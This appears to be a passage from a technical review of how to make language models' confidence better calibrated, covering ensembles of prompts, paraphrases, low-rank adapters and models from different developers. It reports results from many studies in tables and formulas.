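This is Bayes' rule for the probability that prompt *i* is the right one, starting from equal probabilities. The final prediction is the average of the members' probabilities with these weights.

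Because *L<sub>i</sub>* is a total over all the labelled examples, small differences in average loss can produce large differences in weight. If two prompts have average log losses of 0.30 and 0.35 on 50 examples, their totals differ by 2.5, so the better prompt gets *e*<sup>2.5</sup>, or about twelve, times the weight of the other (0.92 against 0.08). With no labelled examples the method reduces to the plain average, and with very many it puts nearly all the weight on the best prompt.

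Tonolini and colleagues ran 100 experiments, testing five instruction-tuned models, from Mistral 7B to Falcon 40B, on ten classification tasks with and without few-shot examples. Each experiment used five instructions written by GPT-3.5, 50 labelled examples and 200 test examples.

| Method | Average change in ECE from one random prompt | Experiments with the best ECE or one not significantly worse |
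|---|---|---|
| One random prompt | – | 42 |
| Five prompts, equal weights | −20.0% | 55 |
| The most accurate prompt on the labelled set | −26.3% | 62 |
| Five prompts, learned weights | −32.1% | 83 |

Picking a single good prompt reduced the ECE more than averaging all five with equal weights. Much of the benefit of learned weights may therefore come from dropping bad instructions, with averaging adding the rest. How much each contributes depends on the task. When MPT-30B sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic, its ECE was 0.462 with a random prompt, 0.450 with the best one, 0.328 with equal weights and 0.271 with learned weights, so nearly all of the improvement came from averaging. On film reviews from IMDb, the corresponding figures were 0.375, 0.277, 0.355 and 0.260, so choosing the prompt helped far more than averaging.

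The IMDb result also suggests that a fall in ECE does not always mean a reduction in overconfidence. The model classified about 92% of those reviews correctly. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, overconfidence can add at most the error rate, about 0.08, to the ECE. If the ECE compares confidence in the chosen class with accuracy, as it usually does, most of the 0.375 came from underconfidence.

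The method needs labelled data and word probabilities, and Tonolini and colleagues tested it only on classification. With five labelled examples, the learned weights overfitted on one of the three tasks they examined and did worse than equal weights. The method also works only for prompts that recur, such as an instruction applied to every item in a task, because a user can learn how reliable they are. It can't weight paraphrases of a single question, since each paraphrase is new and no labelled set can show whether it is a good one.

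### Base and tuned models under paraphrase

*Mapping from Meaning* compares Llama 2 7B with its chat version, which directly tests whether paraphrasing helps tuned models more than base models. It uses 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (trivia) and Natural Questions (queries that people typed into Google). Each question gets twelve sampled answers, either all from one wording or spread over two, three, four or six paraphrases.

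The uncertainty score is the variance of the twelve answers. A procedure first turns each answer into a vector, placing answers with similar meanings close together. The total variance then splits into two parts,

$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{within}} + U_{\text{between}},$$

where the first is the average variance among answers to the same paraphrase and the second is the variance among the paraphrases' average vectors. A high total should indicate a wrong answer. The table gives the AUROC of this score.

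| Paraphrases × answers to each | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.783 | 0.711 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.881 | 0.828 | 0.781 | 0.716 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.881 | 0.825 | 0.779 | 0.729 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

For the base model, spreading the samples over paraphrases made almost no difference. For the chat model, it raised the AUROC by 0.044 on TriviaQA and 0.050 on Natural Questions, closing about half of the gap to the base model on both. More than half of the gain came from the second paraphrase. The number of model calls is the same in every row, apart from the calls needed to write the paraphrases.

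These gains are in ranking. The variance of a set of vectors is not a probability, so it has no ECE, and the experiment cannot show whether the chat model's confidence came closer to its accuracy. However, rewording improved the ranking, whereas applying one temperature to every question would leave the ranking of answers to two-option questions unchanged.

Paraphrasing the prompt also helped GPT-3.5. On TriviaQA, sampling twelve answers to one wording gave an AUROC of 0.835, while sampling one answer to each of six paraphrases gave 0.849. Sampling three answers to each of four paraphrases gave 0.874. The gain depends on the uncertainty score. On Natural Questions, six paraphrases raised the AUROC of the variance score from 0.692 to 0.720, but that of plain answer entropy stayed at about 0.54, barely better than chance.

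The paper also compares paraphrasing with other ways of perturbing GPT-3.5: adding irrelevant tokens to the question, changing the system message, and drawing a random sampling temperature for each answer. Paraphrasing improved AUROC the most and did not lower accuracy. Varying the temperature also improved AUROC but lowered accuracy. Yang and colleagues' models did lose accuracy when they answered reworded questions, but the baselines differ. This paper compared paraphrasing with repeated answers to one randomly chosen paraphrase, so its baseline already reflected any accuracy lost by changing the original wording.

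To measure how far a model's answers depend on wording, the paper uses a prompt sensitivity ratio, the share of the total variance that lies between paraphrases:

$$\rho = \frac{U_{\text{between}} + \epsilon}{U_{\text{total}} + 2\epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = 0.0001.$$

The ratio is above zero even for a model that ignores wording, because averages of a few random answers differ by chance. With *n* answers per paraphrase, the expected ratio for such a model is about 1/*n*, or 0.167 for two paraphrases with six answers each. On TriviaQA, the ratio was 0.340 for the base model and 0.380 for the chat model. On Natural Questions, it was 0.255 and 0.321. The chat model's higher ratios are the paper's evidence that it is more sensitive to wording.

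The formula has a flaw that weakens this evidence. If all twelve answers are identical, both variances are zero and the ratio is one half, even though the wording made no difference. A tuned model that repeats itself more often than its base model gets this value more often, which raises its average ratio. With six paraphrases and two answers to each, the same flaw lowers the average, because both models' ratios are slightly above one half. The chat model's ratio was still higher there, but only by 0.007 on TriviaQA and 0.012 on Natural Questions. The AUROC results do not depend on the ratio and are the stronger reason to think that paraphrasing suits tuned models.

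### Changing the few-shot examples

A few-shot prompt can also vary in which solved examples it contains and in their order. Language models read the examples as one sequence of tokens, and *Mapping from Meaning* notes that changing the order can alter accuracy substantially even in very large models. An ideal learner would reach the same conclusion from any order if the examples were independent draws from the same task. Five examples can appear in 120 orders, so a user who picks one order is relying on an arbitrary choice.

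Averaging over orders removes that arbitrariness but perhaps little of the overconfidence. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) tests this on multiple-choice questions made from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by averaging predictions over one, two, four or eight random orders of the examples. Going from one order to eight lowered the log loss from 1.542 to 1.495 and the ECE from 0.320 to 0.310, while accuracy stayed at about 43%. Nearly all of the reduction in ECE came from the first four orders.

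Reordering can matter more for the passages of evidence from which a model has to answer, which the same paper shuffles. Averaging over the orders reduced the log loss by 0.104 per token for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but by only 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size. In both cases, equal weights gave a log loss within 0.0001 of that from the best possible weights. This makes sense for random orders, since no order is better than another on average. Tonolini and colleagues found the opposite for instructions.

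Replacing the examples changes more than reordering them, because each ensemble member then gets different evidence about the task. In their few-shot experiments, Tonolini and colleagues drew five new labelled examples for each instruction, so the members differed in both wording and examples. This design does not show how much each difference contributed.

A user can also pool such members by taking the highest probability that any member gives each option, then rescaling the results to sum to one. This usually lowers confidence more than averaging does, even when all the members favour the same answer. In the previous section, three members gave the same wrong answer to a two-option question probabilities of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.55, which average 0.81. The highest probabilities for the two options are 0.98 and 0.45, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. Taking the maximum exaggerates the effect of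 disagreement between members, so it changes little when they nearly agree and nothing when they agree exactly. For the members that gave the wrong answer 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99, the result is 0.97, against an average of 0.98.

### Rewordings that change the question

Averaging over variants assumes that they all ask the same thing, but models sometimes change the question when they rewrite it. One science question in *Just rephrase it!* asks what part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the answer is saliva in the mouth. When Llama 2 13B expanded the question, it asked which part would have "the most significant logic-based influence" on breaking food down before the body absorbs it. This version drops the word "first", which makes the small intestine a reasonable answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewritings destroy the meaning entirely and that this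 may be why accuracy falls as the number of rewritings grows.

Such a variant does lower the pool's confidence, which can improve the ECE of an overconfident model for the wrong reason. The model is less confident because it answered a different question, and the reduction applies to right answers as much as to wrong ones. An accuracy figure or a proper score next to the ECE exposes this, as the Brier scores of Mistral 7B did on the easy science questions. Keeping the original wording in the ensemble limits the damage. So does a conservative style of rewriting, though a cautious paraphrase also changes the model's answer less often and gives averaging less to work with. (A related method, input clarification ensembling, deliberately changes the meaning, in order to find out whether a question is ambiguous.)

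Using one model both to paraphrase and to answer has another weakness. If the model misunderstands a term in the question, it may write that misunderstanding into the paraphrases, and its answers to all the variants will then agree but address the wrong question.

### Mistakes that survive every wording

The hardest errors to remove are those that a model makes however the prompt is worded. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes a programming task that involved working backwards through a list and counting steps. Qwen3-8B wrote three different programs for it, but all three behaved identically and left the last element out of the count. A score based on agreement would therefore give high confidence to incorrect code. The samples came from one prompt, and a paraphrase might have produced a different result, but a model that misunderstands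 the algorithm will probably still misunderstand it when the prompt is reworded.

On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the questions correctly in their original wording but only 25.0% correctly in every paraphrase. For GPT-4o the figures were 19.8% and 7.6%. Many of these models' correct answers therefore depend on wording, which an ensemble over rephrased prompts can detect.

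*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested resampling rather than paraphrasing. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash each answered 99 TriviaQA questions, then answered the same questions three more times. DeepSeek made nine mistakes and repeated four of them in all three additional answers. Sonnet made eight and repeated two in all three. These error counts are very small, but for both models, agreement between answers was a worse confidence score than the confidence they stated with their answers. Agreement had an ECE of 0.064 for DeepSeek and 0.144 for Sonnet, compared with 0.029 and 0.048 for stated confidence.

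Stated confidence also depends on wording. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for its probability of being right in two ways, one of which asked for the probability that it was wrong. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, which pushed 4% to 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8. Averaging over several such requests would smooth out these shifts and would work with interfaces that hide token probabilities, but it would not correct a model that overstates its confidence in every phrasing. Meyer and colleagues did not test such averaging. They did average stated confidence with agreement, which brought no reliable benefit.

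In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), models judge whether one variable directly causes another, and agreement across five prompt styles serves as the confidence. The calibration of this confidence varied with the model and dataset, and no single prompt style was consistently best either. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports more consistent gains for models that control robots. Averaging over rephrased instructions reduced calibration error in all three groups of tasks and with each of the three prompts used to generate the rephrasings. Using more instructions generally helped.

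No published study appears to measure how much averaging over paraphrases lowers the ECE of a frontier language model released in 2025 or 2026. The studies that report ECE for this method on question answering used text-davinci-003, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and the base-versus-chat comparison used Llama 2 7B and measured only ranking. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, in which case averaging would help less. Testing this on a closed model would require estimating probabilities from repeated answers to every paraphrase. That would take many more queries, although prompt caching can reduce the cost of any long text that the prompt variants share.

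## Ensembles of low-rank adapters

Each member of a LoRA ensemble makes its own small change to the model's weights, whereas a prompt ensemble leaves them unchanged. Researchers have mostly tested LoRA ensembles on models that became overconfident through supervised fine-tuning on a small dataset. Preference tuning makes models overconfident for other reasons, so these results only partly apply to preference-tuned models.

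### Building the ensemble

A transformer processes text by multiplying vectors by large matrices of weights. LoRA keeps each pretrained matrix *W*\* frozen and adds a trainable correction:

$$W = W^* + c\,BA,$$

where *B* has *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *c* is a fixed constant. The number *r* is the rank, and it is small. In LLaMA-13b, a model with 13 billion parameters, one such matrix has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or 26 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has only 82,000.

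To build an ensemble, a developer trains several adapters on the same frozen model, each with a different random initialization and order of training examples. At test time, the user runs the model on the question once with each adapter and averages the probabilities. Because the adapters are small, storing the model with five of them takes little more memory than storing the model alone.

The usual random start fills *A* with random numbers and *B* with zeros. The product *BA* is then zero, so every member begins as an exact copy of the frozen model and the members agree completely. Training separates them. If *G* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix *W*, the gradients for the two small matrices are

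$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = c\,G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = c\,B^{\top} G.$$

The gradient for *A* is zero at the start because *B* is zero, so the first step changes only *B*. With plain gradient descent and step size γ, it changes the full matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\gamma c^2\, G A^{\top} A.$$

Each member therefore follows only the part of the gradient that its random *A* lets through. Averaged over many random choices of *A*, *A*<sup>⊤</sup>*A* is proportional to the identity, so the members' average first step points along the full gradient. If that gradient pushes towards overconfidence, the average of the members does too.

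### Five adapters on LLaMA-13b

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) introduced ensembles of low-rank adapters in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Earlier ensembles of fine-tuned language models copied every weight for each member, which limited them to models of about 1.5 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on LLaMA-13b, a base model, to answer multiple-choice questions from six datasets. They trained for 20 passes through the data, minimising the log loss of the correct letter, and used five adapters in most experiments.

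They compared the ensemble of separate adapters with two alternatives. A last-layer ensemble freezes everything except the final layer and trains that layer several times. Monte Carlo dropout trains a single adapter while randomly switching off some of its inputs, continues to do so at test time, and averages several passes. Dropout was only marginally better than a single model, and five separate adapters did much better. The table compares the adapters with the last-layer ensemble.

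| Questions | Training questions | Accuracy, adapters | Accuracy, last layer | ECE, adapters | ECE, last layer | Log loss, adapters | Log loss, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 83% | 52% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 1.25 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 85% | 48% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 1.27 |
| ARC, easy | 2,249 | 86% | 72% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| ARC, challenge | 1,119 | 69% | 48% | 0.19 | 0.15 | 1.46 | 1.30 |
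| MMLU, social sciences | 397 | 60% | 46% | 0.28 | 0.19 | 2.72 | 1.47 |
| MMLU, STEM | 411 | 41% | 32% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 4.04 | 1.72 |

The adapters were far more accurate on every set, but the last-layer ensemble had lower ECE and log loss on four of the six, mainly because it had learned less and so was less overconfident.

On the MMLU science and mathematics questions (STEM), the adapter ensemble was right 41% of the time, with an ECE of 0.40. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 81%. Its log loss of 4.04 corresponds to a typical probability of about 2% for the correct answer. Giving all four options 25% would result in a log loss of 1.39, and the ensemble did worse than that on three of the six sets.

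ECE rose almost steadily as the number of training questions fell, which suggests overfitting. With about 400 examples and 20 passes, an adapter can memorise the answers and produce high confidence on every question. The datasets with few training questions are also harder, so the table can't separate the effect of overfitting from that of difficulty.

Wang and colleagues found that averaging an ensemble of five adapters usually gave better accuracy and ECE than the average single adapter, and that the gain from each further adapter shrank as the ensemble grew to 20. On CommonsenseQA, they varied the random initialization and the data order separately. Varying either one alone produced a useful ensemble, but data order contributed more.

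But averaging did not stop the log loss from growing very large on the MMLU sets. Heavy weight decay on *B* did. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step:

$$B \leftarrow (1-\gamma\lambda)B - \gamma g,$$

where *g* is the gradient after the optimiser has rescaled it and λ sets the strength of the decay. The default λ is 0.01, and with the step size of 0.00005 it would shrink *B* by only 0.3% over the whole of training on CommonsenseQA. Wang and colleagues used values from 100 to 1,000, which remove 0.5% to 5% of *B* at every step. Since the entries of *g* are seldom much larger than one, the entries of *B* cannot grow far beyond 1/λ, or 0.001 at the strongest setting.

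Heavy decay therefore keeps every member close to the frozen model, which was well calibrated when prompted with a few examples but often wrong. Heavy decay usually reduced accuracy somewhat. Applying it to *A* alone left the log loss high, and applying it to both matrices reduced accuracy sharply. Decay and averaging together gave the lowest log loss. Stopping early and penalising departures from the frozen model's predictions also keep members close to that model, but when applied strongly they removed most of the benefit of averaging because the members no longer differed.

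Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, repeated the design with five adapters on the base version of Mistral-7b, using smaller steps so that they could follow the model before and after it overfitted. Within a few training passes, the loss on held-out questions began to rise while accuracy barely fell, so the adapters were becoming more confident in their wrong answers. On CommonsenseQA, the ensemble's loss rose much less than a single adapter's because the adapters had become overconfident in different answers. On both MMLU sets, the ensemble was not significantly better than one adapter. Balabanov and Linander attribute this to the small training sets, which the adapters overfitted before learning anything general.

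After training on STEM questions, the adapters disagreed more about new STEM questions than about questions from the two datasets they had not trained on. An ensemble trained on CommonsenseQA became more certain about MMLU social science questions, including those it got wrong, as it overfitted.

In both studies, supervised fine-tuning of a base model caused the overconfidence. The adapters were trained on a proper score but fitted a small sample too closely. Such errors depend partly on the random start and the data order, so averaging can remove some of them. Preference tuning doesn't train on a proper score, and its overconfidence appears in models trained on large datasets. If a developer adds adapters to a preference-tuned model, the overconfidence is already in the frozen weights, so every member starts with it. Training the adapters on labelled answers may then improve calibration,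 but a single adapter would bring that benefit too, so measuring what averaging adds requires comparing the ensemble with one adapter.

### What a shared training history costs

Adapters on one frozen model have nearly all of their training in common. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement this costs. They trained small language models that read text byte by byte, with up to 170 million parameters. At various points they copied a model and let both copies continue with the remaining data in different orders. They then compared the pair's spread, the log loss that pooling saves, with the spread of two models that had differed from the start in both initial weights and data order. If the models branch after *b* out of *T* units of training, the lost share of the spread is approximately

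$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

Branching halfway through training loses about 63% of the spread, and branching with a tenth of training left loses about 82%. Most of the loss comes early because the exponent is close to one half.

| Share of training in common | Spread lost, by the formula | Spread lost, measured in five model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 5–10% |
| 2.5% | 17% | 12–17% |
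| 12.5% | 34% | 30–34% |
| 62.5% | 70% | 62–75% |

(The formula comes from recent web text and the measurements from held-out text like the training data. Fitting those measurements gives nearly the same curve, with 0.846 and 0.467.)

The formula fails when the models share all of their training, because it gives an 86% loss of spread when identical models should lose all of it. It also describes models that continue the same pretraining, whereas an adapter usually learns a new task, which can change the predictions more. The formula therefore can't give a figure for LoRA ensembles of large models, but it suggests that their members retain only a small part of the spread of separately trained models.

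Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also froze each model at 62.5% of its training and trained two adapters on the remaining data, with different random starts and data orders. The adapters' spread was a quarter to half that of two full copies trained from the same point, and 9% to 18% that of independent models. Even when the rank was raised to half the model's width, the spread was less than half that of the full copies.

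For the largest model, pooling two independent runs lowered the loss by about 17 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, while pooling two medium-rank adapters lowered it by only about 2.5 thousandths. The pooled adapters' loss was also 12 to 31 thousandths of a bit higher than that of one full copy that had continued training, so the small gain from pooling did not make up for training fewer weights. The low rank may not be the only reason for the smaller spread, because the full copies resumed with their optimiser's accumulated state and the adapters started afresh.

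### Why some adapter ensembles beat full ones

In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found adapter ensembles better calibrated than "explicit" ensembles, in which every member trains all of its weights. Most of their tests used image classifiers, on CIFAR-100 (a 100-class benchmark), HAM10000 (photographs of skin lesions) and iNaturalist (photographs of 5,089 species). The ensembles had 16 members, or four on iNaturalist.

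| Model | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, ECE | HAM10000, accuracy | HAM10000, ECE | iNaturalist, accuracy | iNaturalist, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all weights trained | 76.6% | 0.145 | 84.1% | 0.139 | 42.6% | 0.293 |
| One network with an adapter | 79.6% | 0.014 | 83.2% | 0.085 | 47.7% | 0.096 |
| Explicit ensemble | 79.8% | 0.100 | 85.8% | 0.105 | 49.6% | 0.199 |
| Adapter ensemble | 82.5% | 0.035 | 88.0% | 0.037 | 49.3% | 0.045 |

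On all three datasets, a single adapter had a lower ECE than the explicit ensemble. Much of the advantage therefore comes from training few weights, which leaves less room for overfitting, rather than from averaging. Averaging more than halved the adapters' ECE on HAM10000 and iNaturalist. On CIFAR-100 it raised the ECE from 0.014 to 0.035, because the adapters were already underconfident and averaging increased the underconfidence, as in Rahaman and Thiery's experiments. Log loss and Brier score still improved, and temperature scaling removed nearly all of the remaining calibration error.

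The explicit ensemble is also a weaker baseline than its name suggests. Its members all started from the same pretrained network, so they too lacked much of the spread that independent pretraining would have given them. Mühlematter and colleagues call it the gold standard, which is fair for fine-tuning a given network, but it is not a deep ensemble of the kind that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced.

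The different baselines do not fully explain the conflict. Mühlematter and colleagues found more disagreement among adapters than among fully trained members, and the largest changes that different adapters made to the weights pointed in almost unrelated directions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found less disagreement among adapters than among full copies from the same checkpoint. The difference in tasks may explain this. An adapter that continues pretraining has little to change, because the frozen model already does the task about as well as a model of its size can. An adapter that teaches an image network a new set of classes has to change a lot, and can do so in many ways. The studies also measure disagreement differently. One counts how often members choose different classes, and the other measures how much pooling reduces log loss.

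This study provides little evidence on text. Mühlematter and colleagues added adapters to BERT, a small language model from 2018, and tested it on SST-2, a task of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The explicit ensemble was slightly more accurate, but the adapter ensemble remained competitive. They advise keeping the rank low unless accuracy suffers, because a high rank can make calibration worse.

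### Bayesian adapters

An ensemble needs one training run per member. Bayesian methods try to obtain many members from one run by describing a whole distribution of plausible weights. Balabanov and Linander give the reasoning for LoRA. Before fine-tuning, they treat the weights as normally distributed around their pretrained values. The negative logarithm of that distribution adds a penalty to the loss,

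$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W - W^*\rVert^2 = \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert BA\rVert^2,$$

leaving out the constant *c*. Here λ expresses how strongly one believes in the pretrained weights before seeing the new data. This is a more principled relative of the heavy weight decay on *B*. In their account, the trained adapters stand in for samples from the distribution that results once the data have been taken into account.

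Bayes-LoRA, a 2024 method by Adam Yang, Maxime Robeyns, Xi Wang and Laurence Aitchison, uses a Laplace approximation instead of samples. It trains one adapter as usual, then fits a normal distribution around the result. The distribution is wider in directions where changing the adapter affects the training loss less. Other methods learn the centre and width of the distribution together during fine-tuning.

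A standard approximation shows what this does to confidence. Suppose a question has two options, the trained adapter's logit for one exceeds the other by μ, and the distribution over adapters gives this gap a variance of *v*. The probability averaged over the distribution is then about

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}}.$$

This works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each question. With μ = 3, the single adapter is 95% confident. If *v* is 4, the averaged confidence is 87%. If *v* is near zero, it stays at 95%, whether or not the answer is right. The method can lower confidence on questions about which the fine-tuning data provide little information, but it keeps the centre of the distribution that training produced, along with any overconfidence there.

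Mühlematter and colleagues compared Bayes-LoRA with their adapter ensemble on SST-2. The ensemble had better accuracy, log loss and Brier score, while Bayes-LoRA had a slightly lower ECE. Bayes-LoRA took more than ten times as long to answer, so its savings were only in training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues expect any method that describes the surroundings of one trained solution to miss the variety among models with separate training histories. Their branching experiments support this but did not include the Bayesian methods.

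### Training members to disagree

Adapters agree too much, so one could reward them for disagreeing. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this on full copies of a model that branched 62.5% of the way through training. They added a term to one copy's loss that rewarded it for disagreeing with the other. The table shows results for the smallest model they tested, with losses in bits per byte.

| Pair of models | Members' average loss | Spread | Loss of the geometric pool |
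|---|---|---|---|
| Branched, no reward | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| Branched, reward of weight 0.5 | 1.5447 | 0.0110 | 1.5337 |
| Branched, reward of weight 1 | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Independent from the start | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

At full weight, the reward raised the spread to two thirds of that among independent models, but the pool hardly improved because the rewarded model got worse. Across four model sizes, the members' higher loss cancelled 93% to 106% of the added spread. At every size, a linear pool did worse with the reward than without it. A large spread is therefore not evidence of a good ensemble if the models were trained to produce it.

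Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, let the members divide the work instead. They train *M* adapters together on one frozen model with the loss

$$\ell_\alpha = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y^*)^{\alpha}\right),$$

where *p<sub>m</sub>*(*y*\*) is the probability that adapter *m* gives to the correct answer and α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is the log loss of the linear pool. As α approaches 0 it becomes the members' average log loss, so each adapter trains as if the others did not exist.

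A variation on their example shows the difference. Suppose there are two training questions. A generalist gives each correct answer a probability of 0.3. One specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.01 and 0.9. A pair of generalists has a loss of 1.20 for any α. A pair of specialists has an average individual loss of 2.36, but pooling their predictions gives each correct answer a probability of 0.455, for a loss of 0.79. Training therefore favours the generalists when α is near 0 and the specialists when α = 1, and the preference switches at α = 0.56.

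During training, each example has the most effect on the adapters that already handle it well. The weight of adapter *m* in the update is *p<sub>m</sub>*(*y*\*)<sup>α</sup> divided by the sum of this quantity over all adapters. In long answers, small differences per token add up. If one adapter's log probability is 0.05 per token higher than another's over 100 tokens, it gets about 150 times the other's weight at α = 1, but only 1.6 times at α = 0.1.

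Cordero-Encinar and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning on MMLU questions to train eight adapters for each of three models with up to eight billion parameters. At α = 0 the adapters behaved alike. At α = 0.8 they specialised, mainly by improving on questions that the frozen model had answered wrongly. But the measure of specialisation uses the correct answer to identify the best adapter, so a user who doesn't know the answer can't pick that adapter and can only average all eight. If one adapter gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 and the other seven give it 0.2, the average is 0.29.

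### Adapters trained on preferences

The same study also trains adapters by preference optimisation. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues use DPO, which learns from pairs of responses to one prompt, a preferred response *y*<sup>+</sup> and a rejected one *y*<sup>−</sup>. Each adapter's probability of ranking the pair correctly is

$$r_m = \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p_m(y^+)}{p_m(y^-)} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

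where σ is the logistic function, *p*<sub>ref</sub> comes from a frozen reference model and β is a constant, here 0.1. In the ensemble loss, *r<sub>m</sub>* takes the place of *p<sub>m</sub>*(*y*\*).

They trained ten rank-4 adapters for each of the three models on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, keeping only pairs with a clear difference in score. Two of the models were instruction-tuned and the third was a base model. They then tested whether the adapters agree on which requests to refuse. Each adapter answered every prompt twelve times, and a language model judged which answers were refusals. The table gives the average refusal rate and, in brackets, the variance of the rate across the ten adapters.

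| Model | Borderline requests, α = 0 | Borderline requests, α = 0.8 | Harmful requests, α = 0 | Harmful requests, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.232 (0.054) | 0.297 (0.118) | 0.662 (0.050) | 0.653 (0.052) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.142 (0.045) | 0.189 (0.096) | 0.281 (0.020) | 0.256 (0.022) |
| Nemotron-3-8B | 0.446 (0.060) | 0.485 (0.141) | 0.678 (0.047) | 0.719 (0.046) |

Training the adapters jointly at α = 0.8 roughly doubled their disagreement over borderline requests and left it almost unchanged for plainly harmful ones. For an average refusal rate *q*, the variance in refusal rate across adapters is at most *q*(1 − *q*), reached when every adapter either always refuses a given prompt or never does. The variance on borderline requests rose from 24–37% of this maximum to 56–63%. Estimating each adapter's refusal rate from only twelve answers adds noise, but this raises the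 variance by at most 0.02.

Preference-trained adapters on one frozen model can disagree, and joint training can concentrate the disagreement on the prompts where the right behaviour is least clear. This disagreement is useful for deciding when to ask a person, but it does not measure overconfidence. There is no agreed correct answer on whether to refuse a borderline request, so a probability cannot be checked against one. The study also reports no ECE, log loss or Brier score for questions that do have agreed answers.

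The ten adapters probably share much of their overconfidence. DPO's loss falls whenever an adapter makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, whether or not the preferred response is true. All ten learn from the same pairs and the same reference model. They also see the same batches in the same order, without the variation that Wang and colleagues found more useful than random initialization. Joint training at a higher α makes up for some of that, but every adapter still learns from preferences that favor a confident tone. Comparing one DPO adapter with the pool of ten on questions with known answers would test whether the overconfidence is shared.

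## Combining models from different developers

Models from different developers share no weights, and each developer tunes its own model on its own data. Their errors should therefore be less correlated than those of adapters on one frozen model, though the correlation can still be high. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different language models that forecast events. At that correlation, three models are worth only about 1.2 independent ones. Combining models from different developers is also difficult in practice because they divide text into tokens differently, some are much better than others, and some interfaces return only text.

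### Matching answers instead of tokens

Suppose one model has a single token for "Canberra" and gives it a probability of 0.80. Another model splits the word into "Can", with a probability of 0.70, followed by "berra", with a probability of 0.98. Averaging the two models at the first token would mix the probability of a whole word with that of a fragment, which could also begin a sentence like "Can you clarify?". Averaging the probabilities of the complete answer, which are 0.80 for the first model and 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.69 for the second, gives 0.74.

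Researchers have also found ways to map one vocabulary onto another, and *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) cites two of them. This kind of pooling needs every model's token probabilities at every step, which many companies' interfaces do not return. Pooling over answers works with text alone, in four steps:

1. Ask each model the same question several times.
2. Put all the models' answers together and group them by meaning. A common test is whether each of two answers implies the other, as judged by another language model.
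3. For each model, calculate the share of its answers that falls into each group.
4. Average these shares over the models.

If *s<sub>k</sub>*(*c*) is the share of model *k*'s answers in group *c*, the pooled probability is

$$\bar p(c) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(c),$$

where the weights *w<sub>k</sub>* sum to one. *CUSP* (2026) uses this pool for models that answer questions about images. Here are three invented models, each asked ten times for the capital of Australia, with equal weights:

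| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **Mean** | **0.60** | **0.37** | **0.03** |

The models' average confidence in their own favourite answers is 0.83, and the pool's confidence in Canberra is 0.60.

The grouping has to cover all the models' answers at once, because groups made separately for each model would not match. Mistakes are also more likely than with one model. *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems* (2025) notes that different models' answers vary a lot in format and length. If the grouping separates a one-word answer from a full sentence with the same meaning, the models appear to disagree, which wrongly lowers the pool's confidence.

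The same paper warns that uncertainty scores from different models are usually not comparable. A confidence of 0.9 may correspond to 90% accuracy in one model and 60% in another, but an unweighted average gives both scores the same weight.

When a closed model returns only text, another option is to run other models on its output. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) runs two models from one family over a closed model's reasoning and counts the tokens on which their predictions strongly differ. A higher count should mean less reliable reasoning. The method assumes that this relationship is about the same for every pair of models.

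### Selecting members that agree

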